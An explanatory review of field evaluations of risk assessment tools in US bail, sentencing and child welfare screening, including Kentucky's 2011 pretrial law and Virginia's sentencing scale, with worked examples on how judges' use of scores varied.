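# Risk assessment algorithms in courts and child welfare: what field evaluations found and how use varied among the people who decide

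## What risk assessment tools do and what it means to follow one

A risk assessment tool is a statistical model or points scale that uses recorded facts about a person or family to score the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Many American courts consult these scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Courts in many high-income countries consult them at sentencing, and some parole boards and child welfare agencies use them too. The score usually goes to a judge or caseworker, who makes the decision.

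Risk assessment tools predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point to the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a 1990s tool that its makers offered as a systematic alternative to clinical judgment. Most tools in use today still rely on conventional statistics. The reviewers could identify only one working system that uses more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

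The tools are common and contested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that put over 60% of the US population in jurisdictions with a pretrial tool. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted the tools, called for their abolition and described the scores as "very weak guesses about the future". *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) responded that judges will estimate risk with or without a tool, usually in a few minutes per case, and that the tools should fairly be compared with unaided judgment rather than with perfection. Much of this dispute is about the quality of the scores, but what happens to a defendant also depends on the person who reads them.

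### From record to score to decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US pretrial tool, is a good example of the steps because anyone can calculate its scores by hand. It uses nine factors, including age, the nature of the current charge and several items of criminal history, but not race or gender. In most places, staff look the factors up in local databases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes guidance for courts that use the PSA. Each factor carries points, with more for those more strongly linked to the outcome. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrests.

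Suppose that police arrest a 34-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction and missed two court dates, one eight months ago and the other six years ago. On the scale for missed court dates in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the conviction adds 1 point, a single missed date in the past two years adds 2, and an older one adds 1. His total of 4 points converts to a score of 4. Suppose also that he scores 3 on the separate scale for new arrests and has no violence flag. If a clerk had overlooked the more recent missed date, he would have had 2 points and a score of 3 on the first scale, so the score depends on how complete the record is as well as on what he did.

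To turn risk scores into a recommendation, a court needs a rule that assigns an action to each combination of scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe the rule in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they ran a randomised trial of the PSA. A fixed formula combined the scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, and recommended either cash bail, which requires the arrested person to deposit money, or a signature bond, which does not. Other places assign different actions to the same scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* advises courts to use the table of scores only to choose among levels of release, and never to include detention in it.

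So the shoplifter's scores might produce a recommendation of "cash bail" in one county and "release with reminders of the court date" in the next. Suppose the judge learns that the man missed his recent court date because he was in hospital, and releases him with reminders. The judge has overridden the tool in the first county but agreed with it in the second, even though the man, his scores and the decision are the same.

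At bail, a judge or other judicial officer decides, and the main issues are whether the defendant will flee or commit a new crime. At sentencing, a score can inform the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the sentence, restrictions such as electronic tagging, and referral to treatment, according to *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022). But sentencing judges also have to consider retribution and deterrence, so a judge may agree with a score that a person is low-risk and still imprison them for a grave offence.

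Call workers at a child maltreatment hotline must screen each report in (send it for investigation) or out (close it without one). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes this process with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. The county holds hundreds of data items on the people in a report, from earlier welfare cases to jail records, more than a worker can take in during a call. The AFST used one model to estimate each child's chance of removal from home and another to estimate the chance of a further report. It converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or higher, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's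 approval.

The county meant the score to help most when the caller's information was vague or incomplete. It did not expect workers to follow the score every time, since a recent investigation or a detail from the call might matter more. How often workers followed the score is therefore a poor test of whether the tool works.

### Three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions that people often conflate in this debate: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it.

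Predictive accuracy is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The percentage of correct predictions is a simpler measure, but it is misleading when the outcome is rare. Typically no more than 3% of people on pretrial release are rearrested for a violent crime, so a tool that classified everyone as safe would be right at least 97% of the time but useless.

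*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and reported AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75, counting only studies that had more than 500 people and were not written by the tool's developers. At 0.70, about three in ten such pairs are ranked in the wrong order. The pretrial reviewers call their results typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call a largely overlapping range "poor to moderate". These labels are not informative, because published cut-offs for a good AUC conflict, and Fazel and colleagues refused to apply any.

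AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, so a tool can have a respectable AUC even if every probability it gives is too high. Calibration measures whether the predicted outcome occurs for about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk. Only two of the 36 studies in the sentencing review reported it. Both concerned Static-99, a scale for sexual offending, and in one of them the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still judged the evidence too thin to show which tools predict best, or how any of them would perform outside the place where researchers tested it.

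Whether tools predict better than people is less settled than the tools' advocates suggest. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin cite decades of research in which statistical prediction beat unaided human judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the direct comparisons in criminal justice mixed and distrust the setting of many of them. Laboratory studies give volunteers a short, clean list of relevant facts, which bail judges don't get. In the best-known of these studies, by Dressel and Farid (2018), lay people did about as well as the tool, but they learned after each guess whether it was right. In later experiments without that feedback, people did considerably worse. Comparisons in real courts have a different weakness. A judge's decision is not a forecast, so researchers have to guess what the judge predicted.

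Even a tool that predicts better than judges will not improve their decisions if they follow it only when they already agree with it. Its value depends on how good its advice is in the cases where the judge would otherwise have decided differently, and on whether the judge follows it in those cases. A tool that does worse than the judge overall could still help a judge who knew when to rely on it. The judge has information that no database holds, such as the hospital stay, but the tool weighs a criminal record the same way every time, which a tired judge may not do.

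In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people who saw a tool's advice predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the tool alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compare three ways of deciding: human alone, human with tool, and tool alone. Any of the three can perform best, and we can't tell which from the tool's AUC.

Comparing jail populations before and after a tool is introduced also won't settle what effect the tool had. Liu and colleagues point out that tools often arrive together with other changes, such as reforms in prosecutors' offices, which makes it hard to tell which change reduced the jail population.

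### Agreement is not influence

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation, whether or not the tool affected that decision. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Influence is how much showing people the score or recommendation changes their decisions. Agreement rates cannot measure influence, although officials often quote them as if they did.

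Part of any agreement is arithmetic. If a tool recommends release in 80 cases out of 100, and a judge who has never heard of the tool releases 80 people out of 100 by lottery, the two will match in about 68 cases (64 releases and 4 detentions). Real judges do better than a lottery because they read the same criminal record that the tool uses. To find the influence, someone has to compare similar cases with the recommendation hidden and with it shown. Here are two invented courts:

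| | Agreement, recommendation hidden | Agreement, recommendation shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 85 of 100 cases | 86 of 100 cases | 1 |
| Court B | 55 of 100 cases | 75 of 100 cases | 20 |

The judges in Court A would have made nearly the same decisions without the tool, while in Court B the recommendation changed at least one decision in five. An official who looked only at the middle column of figures would wrongly conclude that Court A follows the tool more closely. The Court B figure is a minimum because it measures net change. If seeing the recommendation turned ten overrides into agreements and ten agreements into overrides, the agreement rate would stay the same even though twenty decisions had changed.

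The trial in Dane County is a real example of the same pattern. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5% when the judge had. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the tool. Even where the recommendation did change a decision, the change could have been for the worse.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

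To tell whether a change was for the better, an evaluator needs to know what each person would have done if released. This is unknown for people who were kept in jail. Evaluators can observe only the outcome that followed the decision that was made, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical example, judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 300. Police later rearrest 105 of the 700, or 15%. An evaluator then works out what the tool would have recommended for all 1,000.

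| | Tool recommends release | Tool recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 650 people, 85 rearrests | 50 people, 20 rearrests |
| Judge detained | 150 people, outcome unknown | 150 people, outcome unknown |

The tool would have released 800 people. The judges released 650 of them, and 85 of those were rearrested. The judges kept the other 150 in jail, so we don't know how many of them would have been rearrested if released. The total under the tool could be anywhere from 85 to 235, or 11% to 29% of the 800, so the tool could be much better than the judges or much worse.

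Any estimate of the missing outcomes depends on how similar those 150 people were to the 650. If they had been rearrested at the same rate, they would add about 20 rearrests, for a total of 105, and the tool would appear to free 100 more people without increasing crime. But the judges may have had reasons that the database lacks. Perhaps some of the 150 threatened a witness in open court. If their true rate was 40%, they would add 60 rearrests, and crime would increase.

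Outcome records let researchers check a tool's disagreements with human decisions in only one direction. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work for a small-loans company. He could check the model where it would have refused loans that officers made, because the borrowers had either repaid or not, but he had no repayment records where it would have made loans that officers refused. A tool meant to reduce jailing has the same problem with its most important recommendations, which are to release people whom judges jailed. Similarly, when a child welfare hotline screens out a report, no investigation starts, so nobody learns what an investigator would have found.

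A randomised trial gets around part of this, by a neat piece of bookkeeping that Ben-Michael and colleagues set out formally. Divide defendants at random into two groups of 1,000, and show judges the recommendation in only one. Random division means that both groups contain about the same number of people, call it *T*, who would be rearrested if released. Nobody knows *T*. Judges can err by releasing someone who is then rearrested, and those errors are on file. They can also err by detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and the number of those is the number detained, minus *T*, plus the rearrests among people released. Adding the two kinds of error gives:

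errors = 2 × rearrests + number detained − *T*

Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, judges without the tool detain 300 people and see 105 rearrests, while judges with the tool detain 280 and see 104. An error is either a needless detention or a release that ends in rearrest. If *T* is the number of people who would be rearrested if everyone were released, judges make 510 − *T* errors without the tool and 488 − *T* with it. *T* cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the tool has prevented 22 errors per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of errors in either group remains unknown. This calculation counts the two kinds of error equally, but *T* still cancels if they are weighted differently. The method also requires that showing the recommendation affects the defendant only through the judge's decision.

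The trial can give only a range of estimates for the tool alone, because no court in it releases people solely on the tool's recommendation. No study design can fix the problems with using rearrest as the outcome, since rearrest depends partly on where police patrol, and much crime never reaches a police record.

### Available is not the same as used

Trials of this kind can usually control only whether the decision maker receives the tool. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of making a tool available, averaged over decision makers who used it and those who did not.

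In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 hearings, researchers place a score in the file for a random 500. Judges release 350 people (70%) in the hearings with a score and 325 (65%) in the hearings without one. Placing the score in the file therefore raises the release rate by 5 percentage points, which is the intention-to-treat effect. If judges open the score in only half of the 500 files, the average effect in those hearings is 10 points, provided that an unopened score changes nothing. Comparing opened files with unopened ones is not a sound way to estimate this effect, since judges may open the score only when a case is hard.

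The 5-point figure is more useful to a county deciding whether to buy the tool, because its own judges will also leave some scores unopened. To judge how persuasive the score is, the 10-point figure is the better guide. A small effect alone could mean that everyone reads the score and gives it little weight, or that a few people rely on it heavily and the rest never look at it.

### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

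People can misuse a tool by relying on it too little or too much. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool's recommendations after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is right more often than the person. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool despite available information that it is wrong. In the shoplifter's case, a judge with algorithm aversion might ignore the score because an earlier defendant with a low score disappeared. A judge with automation bias might accept the recommendation of cash bail without asking about the missed court date.

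In their review of the research, De-Arteaga and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the tool raised no alarm. Errors of omission are more frightening at a child welfare hotline, where a worker may close the report on a worrying call because the tool gave it a low score.

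Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that research on automation bias and research on algorithm aversion come from different kinds of work. Much of the evidence for automation bias concerns pilots and medical diagnosis, where a careful person could check the answer. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best tool is often visibly wrong. Bail, sentencing and child protection decisions depend on such forecasts, which gives some reason to expect aversion to be more common than automation bias there. They see no sign in the court studies so far that judges rely too heavily on the tools, though those studies cover only a few tools.

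The same tool may still meet aversion in one office and automation bias in another, depending on who works there and under what conditions. Several workforce characteristics could plausibly matter. Some of the expectations below come from the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, and others are only reasonable guesses:

- Experience. Veterans have their own sense of a case and more memories of the tool's mistakes, both of which favour overriding it. Newcomers have less to set against a score. But studies also link automation bias to people's experience and confidence, so the direction is not safe to assume.
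- Turnover. Where staff leave quickly, most of the workforce is always new, and few people stay long enough to learn where the tool goes wrong.
- Profession and training. A judge's office rests on independent judgment, and a call worker's job involves more procedure. Training can teach either of them what the score leaves out.
- Workload. Time pressure and complicated tasks increase reliance on automated advice. Bail hearings that last a few minutes have plenty of the first.
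- Supervision. If an override needs a supervisor's signature and agreement needs nothing, agreement is the easier course on a busy afternoon.
- Accountability. People who must answer socially for their decisions show less automation bias in experiments. An elected judge might nonetheless fear the headline about a high-scoring defendant who was let out, and follow a harsh recommendation for that reason.
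- Control. People who have some say over a tool's output are more willing to use it, even at a cost in accuracy.

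## Kentucky: judges and the 2011 law on pretrial release

Kentucky's judges could see risk scores long before they received recommendations based on them. The state began using pretrial scoring in 1976, according to an article from the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 the legislature attached a recommendation to the scores without changing the scoring, so Kentucky is one of the few places where researchers can estimate the effect of a recommendation on its own. They could also observe the law's effect fade over time.

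### What House Bill 463 required

House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of growth in Kentucky's incarcerated population. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes how bail decisions worked at the time. An officer of the state's pretrial service interviewed each arrested person and filled in the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a scale of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and having no verified local address added 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

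Within 24 hours of booking, the officer usually telephoned a judge. The officer told the judge the charges, what had allegedly happened and the defendant's risk level, but not the points used to calculate it. The judge then decided on pretrial release within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant and before any prosecutor had reviewed the charges.

The 2011 law required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. It recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough.

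The 2011 law called for a large change in judges' practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that the legislature would have had to limit the recommendation to scores below 4 to match what judges were already doing. It instead covered every score below 14. Neither cut-off follows from the scale itself, so choosing one was a political decision about how many people should have to pay to leave jail.

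### Release without bail rose, then slipped back

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) was the first evaluation of the law. Stevenson used an interrupted time series, which tracks an outcome over time to see whether it departs from its earlier trend at the date of a reform. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people who left jail without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020), and by more among those with low or moderate scores.

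That figure does not measure how many more people got out of jail, because some of the defendants whom judges newly excused from paying money bail would have paid it and got out anyway. The law saved them money, which matters to a poor family, but it did not get them out any sooner. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who use Kentucky as one of two case studies, stress that the effects of risk assessment tools depend on how judges use them.

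By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of the state's cases were subject to money bail. Ashley Spalding, the centre's research director, also noticed judges overriding the tool.

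Habit is a plausible explanation for the fading, but a before-and-after study can't separate it from other changes. Kentucky replaced its own scale with the PSA in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were using different scores than judges in 2011. Albright's history of the state's tools mentions no later replacement. Kentucky's judges are also elected, and some who decided cases in 2016 had probably not been on the bench when the law took effect. Still, a similar fading among sentencing judges in Virginia makes it less likely that the change of tool explains everything.

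Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) found that this cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests was too small to distinguish from chance. Low-level arrestees are an easy group to release, so we can't assume that the results would hold for everyone with a moderate score. But the results do suggest that the 2011 law would have shortened more jail stays if judges had overridden its recommendation less often.

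### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the effect of the law as a whole. Albright, who had already studied Kentucky bail decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), tried to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. She used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because they received no recommendation under the law. Her 2024 paper uses more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scale's questions and points stayed the same.

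Before the law, judges granted release without money bail to about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright compared the change for this group with the change for high-risk defendants, whose rate barely changed, and estimated that the law raised the rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half.

Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Those with 13 points were labelled moderate risk and received the recommendation, while those with 14 were labelled high risk and did not. The label alone may sway a judge, but its effect can be estimated separately because the labels existed before the law, and because between 5 and 6 points the label changes but the recommendation does not. The table gives Albright's estimates, in percentage points, of how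 much more often judges granted release without money bail just below each boundary than just above it.

| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate risk | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.1 | 13.7 |

At the moderate–high boundary, the gap grew by 7.6 points, from 6.1 to 13.7. Some of that growth could have come from judges who had ignored risk levels until the law made them pay attention. At the low–moderate boundary, the gap before the law was 81% of its later size (6.7 ÷ 8.3), which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 81% of cases. If they had used it in every case, the earlier gap at the moderate–high boundary would have been about 7.5 points (6.1 ÷ 0.81). Subtracting that from 13.7 leaves 6.2 points for the effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided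 money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40%. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), gives a range of 30–40%.

These estimates depend on less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had revised the scale in March 2011. Albright also reports a simpler check that avoids most of the arithmetic, using the roughly 7% of cases in which the charge was a misdemeanour and the defendant had no risk factors. A judge who heard those facts already knew that the defendant was low-risk, so the label gave no new information. Before the law, judges granted 66% of these defendants release without money bail, and the rate still rose by about 15 points afterwards.

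House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This would have removed some of the mildest cases from those that judges decided by phone, and the more serious mix that remained could hide part of a rise in release. Albright dropped the affected offences from her analysis, using the Louisville police department's procedures to identify them. That correction is approximate, since officers kept some discretion to arrest and other departments may have applied the change differently. But a change in policing seems unlikely to have affected defendants with 13 points and not those with 14.

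### What a mistake costs a judge

Judges already had the risk level, but a recommendation still changed their decisions. Albright argues that it did so by reducing the blame they would face for a mistake. An elected judge who releases someone without bail can expect blame if police arrest that person again. If the legislature recommended the release, it takes some of the blame.

In her model, the judge compares the criticism to expect from each choice. For money bail, this is the chance that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by the criticism the judge would face for jailing them. For release without bail, it is the chance of a missed court date or new arrest, multiplied by the criticism that would follow.

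Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, which would bring the judge 10 units of blame. Release then has an expected penalty of 2 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge counts jailing them as a penalty of 3 units, bail has an expected penalty of 1.5, so the judge sets bail. If the legislature then recommends release and the blame for a mistake falls to 7 units, the expected penalty for release drops to 1.4. The judge now chooses release, even though their opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

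By the same reasoning, a recommendation to detain should make judges harsher. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail killed six people, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

Albright's results are good evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but they do not show that judges released more people because the recommendations protected them from blame. She does not measure blame, and her direct evidence for it is anecdotal, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Judges may instead have released more people because they felt bound to respect the statute, or because they treated the recommendation as a default and did not bother to give a reason for departing from it. Protection from blame also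 does not by itself explain why judges gradually returned to their earlier practice, since a state law should protect them as much in its fifth year as in its first.

The result also has limited application elsewhere because Kentucky's recommendation came from the state legislature. A table of recommended actions drawn up by a county committee would give a judge much less protection from blame.

### The same score, a different response

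Before the law, judges released low-risk and moderate-risk Black and white defendants without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 percentage points higher for white defendants, although all these defendants had the same recommendation. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but the gap also appears between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

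She also calculates that if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, purely because more of them scored as high-risk. The actual difference was 9.3 points, so most of it came from the judges' discretion, not from the scale.

The obvious suspicion is that individual judges followed the recommendation for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones. Most of the gap seems to have another source. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Judges who saw mostly white defendants responded more to the law. Here are two invented counties where every defendant has a low or moderate score and each judge treats Black and white defendants alike:

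| | White defendants | Black defendants | Release without money bail, before the law | Release without money bail, after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 900 | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| County B | 600 | 400 | 30% | 30% |

Before the law, 30% of defendants in each racial group avoid money bail. After it, 42% of white defendants avoid it (630 of 1,500, with 450 in County A and 180 in County B), compared with 34% of Black defendants (170 of 500, with 50 in County A and 120 in County B). The gap across the two counties has grown from zero to 8 points, even though there is still no gap within either county.

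When Albright allows each judge to have a separate response to the law, the extra racial gap in Kentucky shrinks from 8.0 points to 1.7, which is not statistically significant. Stevenson also found no remaining change in racial disparities once she allowed each circuit court to follow its own trend. But Albright's 1.7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it does not show that individual judges were even-handed. The racial comparison comes from her 2024 draft, and the 2025 version omits it from the abstract and the outline.

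Albright studied 114 judges who had each made at least 50 bail decisions before the law and 50 after it, and found that the response to the recommendation was 4.1 points weaker for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in a judge's caseload. She suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect less political cover for leniency. If she is right, race still affects the outcome even when a judge treats everyone in the courtroom alike. But the pattern could also reflect differences between urban and rural counties, since it loses statistical significance once she accounts for whether a county is rural.

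Counties still differed widely after the switch to the PSA. In 2018, according to *Justice on a Budget*, 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released without financial conditions, compared with 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County.

Experience explains little of the difference between judges. Among the 94 judges whose backgrounds Albright could trace, ten more years on the bench was associated with a response 1 to 3 points weaker, depending on what else she accounted for, and any of those estimates could be due to chance. Whether a judge had faced an opponent in the 2010 election also made no clear difference. That result doesn't support an explanation based on political blame, though a sample of 94 judges could easily miss a moderate effect. Together with the judges' race and gender, their past rearrest rates and local crime, these characteristics account for only about 30% of the variation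 in how judges responded.

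## Virginia and Pennsylvania: judges and risk scores at sentencing

Sentencing judges weigh punishment as well as risk, so their overrides are harder to interpret than those of bail judges. Virginia offers some of the best evidence because it introduced a risk assessment tool for felony sentencing statewide in 2002 and kept records of every felony sentence before and after.

### A tick on the cover sheet

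In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A new sentencing commission built a points scale to identify which offenders to divert. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the version that courts used from July 2002 until 2013.

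The scale covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies. It excluded anyone with a current or earlier violent conviction, anyone who had sold large quantities of cocaine and anyone whose offence carried a mandatory term. It applied only where the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison, because other people did not need to be diverted.

The commission used the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find what predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Points depended on the offence and criminal record, as well as age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier stays in adult jails or prisons.

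A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheet after conviction. The commission set a cut-off to identify the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. If a defendant's total fell below it, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative to a guidelines sentence of more than 12 months in prison was probation or a shorter jail term, and the alternative to a guidelines sentence of jail was probation or some other sentence without confinement. Judges could find the score by looking through the worksheets, but the worksheets gave no probability of reoffending.

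Judges could ignore the tick. They had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the guidelines, and the tick widened the range of sentences that counted as within them. A judge could therefore send a low-risk defendant to prison for the usual term without giving a reason, whereas Kentucky's judges had to give at least a brief one.

Stevenson and Doleac refer to judges for brevity, but prosecutors made some of the choices they measure. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the prosecution and defence had already agreed, and both sides could see the risk assessment while they bargained. Officials completed the worksheet for only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible. Commission staff told the researchers that officials were more likely to skip it when a plea deal had fixed the sentence.

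### Sentences shifted, but incarceration and crime did not fall

The researchers published a revised version of the paper five years later (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024). Its main comparisons use about 64,700 felony sentences from July 2000 to June 2004, covering the two years before and the two years after the tool was introduced.

Like Albright in Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants on either side of a cut-off (regression discontinuity). In the 2019 version, defendants just below the line, who got the tick recommending diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, where the average sentence was 10.7 months. This estimate is imprecise, and the data would fit a difference of anywhere from a few days to more than three months. The tick clearly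 influenced sentencing, although judges diverted only 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

To estimate the tool's overall effect, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in outcomes for eligible defendants with the change over the same years for defendants whom the scale did not cover. The appendix gives these estimates:

| Outcome | Change after the tool's introduction |
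|---|---|
| Share sent to jail or prison | up 1.0 percentage point |
| Sentence length | up 4% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | up 0.8 percentage points |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers found no sign that they were diverging before 2002.

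The tool could only recommend leniency, yet it did not reduce incarceration, probably because judges also took a missing tick as a sign of higher risk. Before 2002, no cover sheet had a tick. Afterwards, a missing tick showed that a defendant had not qualified as low-risk. The 2019 version estimates that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

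If that reshuffling had imprisoned the people more likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen even with the same number of people in prison. No measure in the appendix shows a reliable fall. Over the three years after release, rather than after sentencing, felony reconvictions rose by 1.6 percentage points. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, although new felony charges show no clear rise.

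One reason may be that the scale gave judges little useful information. Its AUC was 0.58, close to the bottom of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with more information, including exact age and race, but its AUC was only 0.59. People convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences resemble one another more than offenders in general do, so they are hard to rank by risk. The researchers also found that prison made high-risk people less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that prison increased their reoffending and so cancelled out the benefit of locking them up.

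Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet after its introduction in 2001 people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that they could cite a low score in their defence if a person they had treated leniently committed another crime. This explanation is similar to Albright's account of blame in Kentucky, and neither has been tested. The estimate comes from the 2019 version of the paper and is based on a small group, as sex offenders made up only 3% of cases.

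Judges appeared to use the nonviolent scale less over time, much as the effect of Kentucky's law faded. In 2019 Stevenson and Doleac took this as a sign that judges did not find the scale useful. They did not repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2024 version. Other explanations are possible, such as new judges joining the bench.

### Who received leniency

When judges departed from the recommendations, they consistently gave some kinds of defendant shorter sentences than others with the same score. The table uses estimates from the appendix, converted to percentages. Each row compares people with the same risk score, guidelines sentence and judge.

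| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

These figures reflect both whether someone was locked up and for how long, because the calculation treats every sentence under two weeks as two weeks. In the 2019 version's analysis of diversion alone, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones with the same score and guidelines sentence. The gap appeared both among people with a tick and among those without one, only 16% of whom were diverted.

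How the scale adds up points may account for some of this. A 22-year-old gets 13 points for age, so a 45-year-old with the same total must have gotten those points elsewhere, probably from arrests, convictions and incarceration. A judge who cares about what people have done will see these two defendants quite differently.

The differences barely change when the researchers also account for their own machine-learning estimate of risk. So judges do not seem to have been correcting the scale with other facts in the criminal record. They may have been using unrecorded information, such as the presence of a supportive family in the courtroom.

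The 2019 version looks separately at the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off. Even these judges were lenient to young defendants. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' sentences in their courts by about as much as it did statewide, and by far less than if judges had fully complied with it. Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants' in these courts, although the racial gap showed no clear change statewide. Reoffending did not fall in these courts either.

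### If judges had always followed the recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if every low-risk defendant had been diverted. They had to decide whether diversion meant probation or a shorter jail term for people whose guidelines sentence was prison, since Virginia's rules allowed either, and whether judges would keep sentencing everyone else as they had. The table gives the appendix's results in percentage points, with the change for defendants under 23 relative to older ones in the last column.

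| Low-risk defendants | Other defendants | Change in share incarcerated | Extra change for under-23s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confinement | Actual sentence | −19.3 | +12.1 |
| No confinement, or 12 months' jail if the guidelines recommended prison | Actual sentence | −7.3 | +7.6 |
| No confinement | Average sentence for their score and guidelines | −7.3 | +15.8 |
| No confinement, or 12 months' jail if the guidelines recommended prison | Average sentence for their score and guidelines | +4.7 | +11.4 |

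The increase in the last row is probably an artefact of giving everyone the average sentence. If half of a group goes to prison for a year and half goes free, the average sentence puts all of them in prison for six months. The other rows suggest that full compliance would have achieved much of the diversion the legislature wanted.

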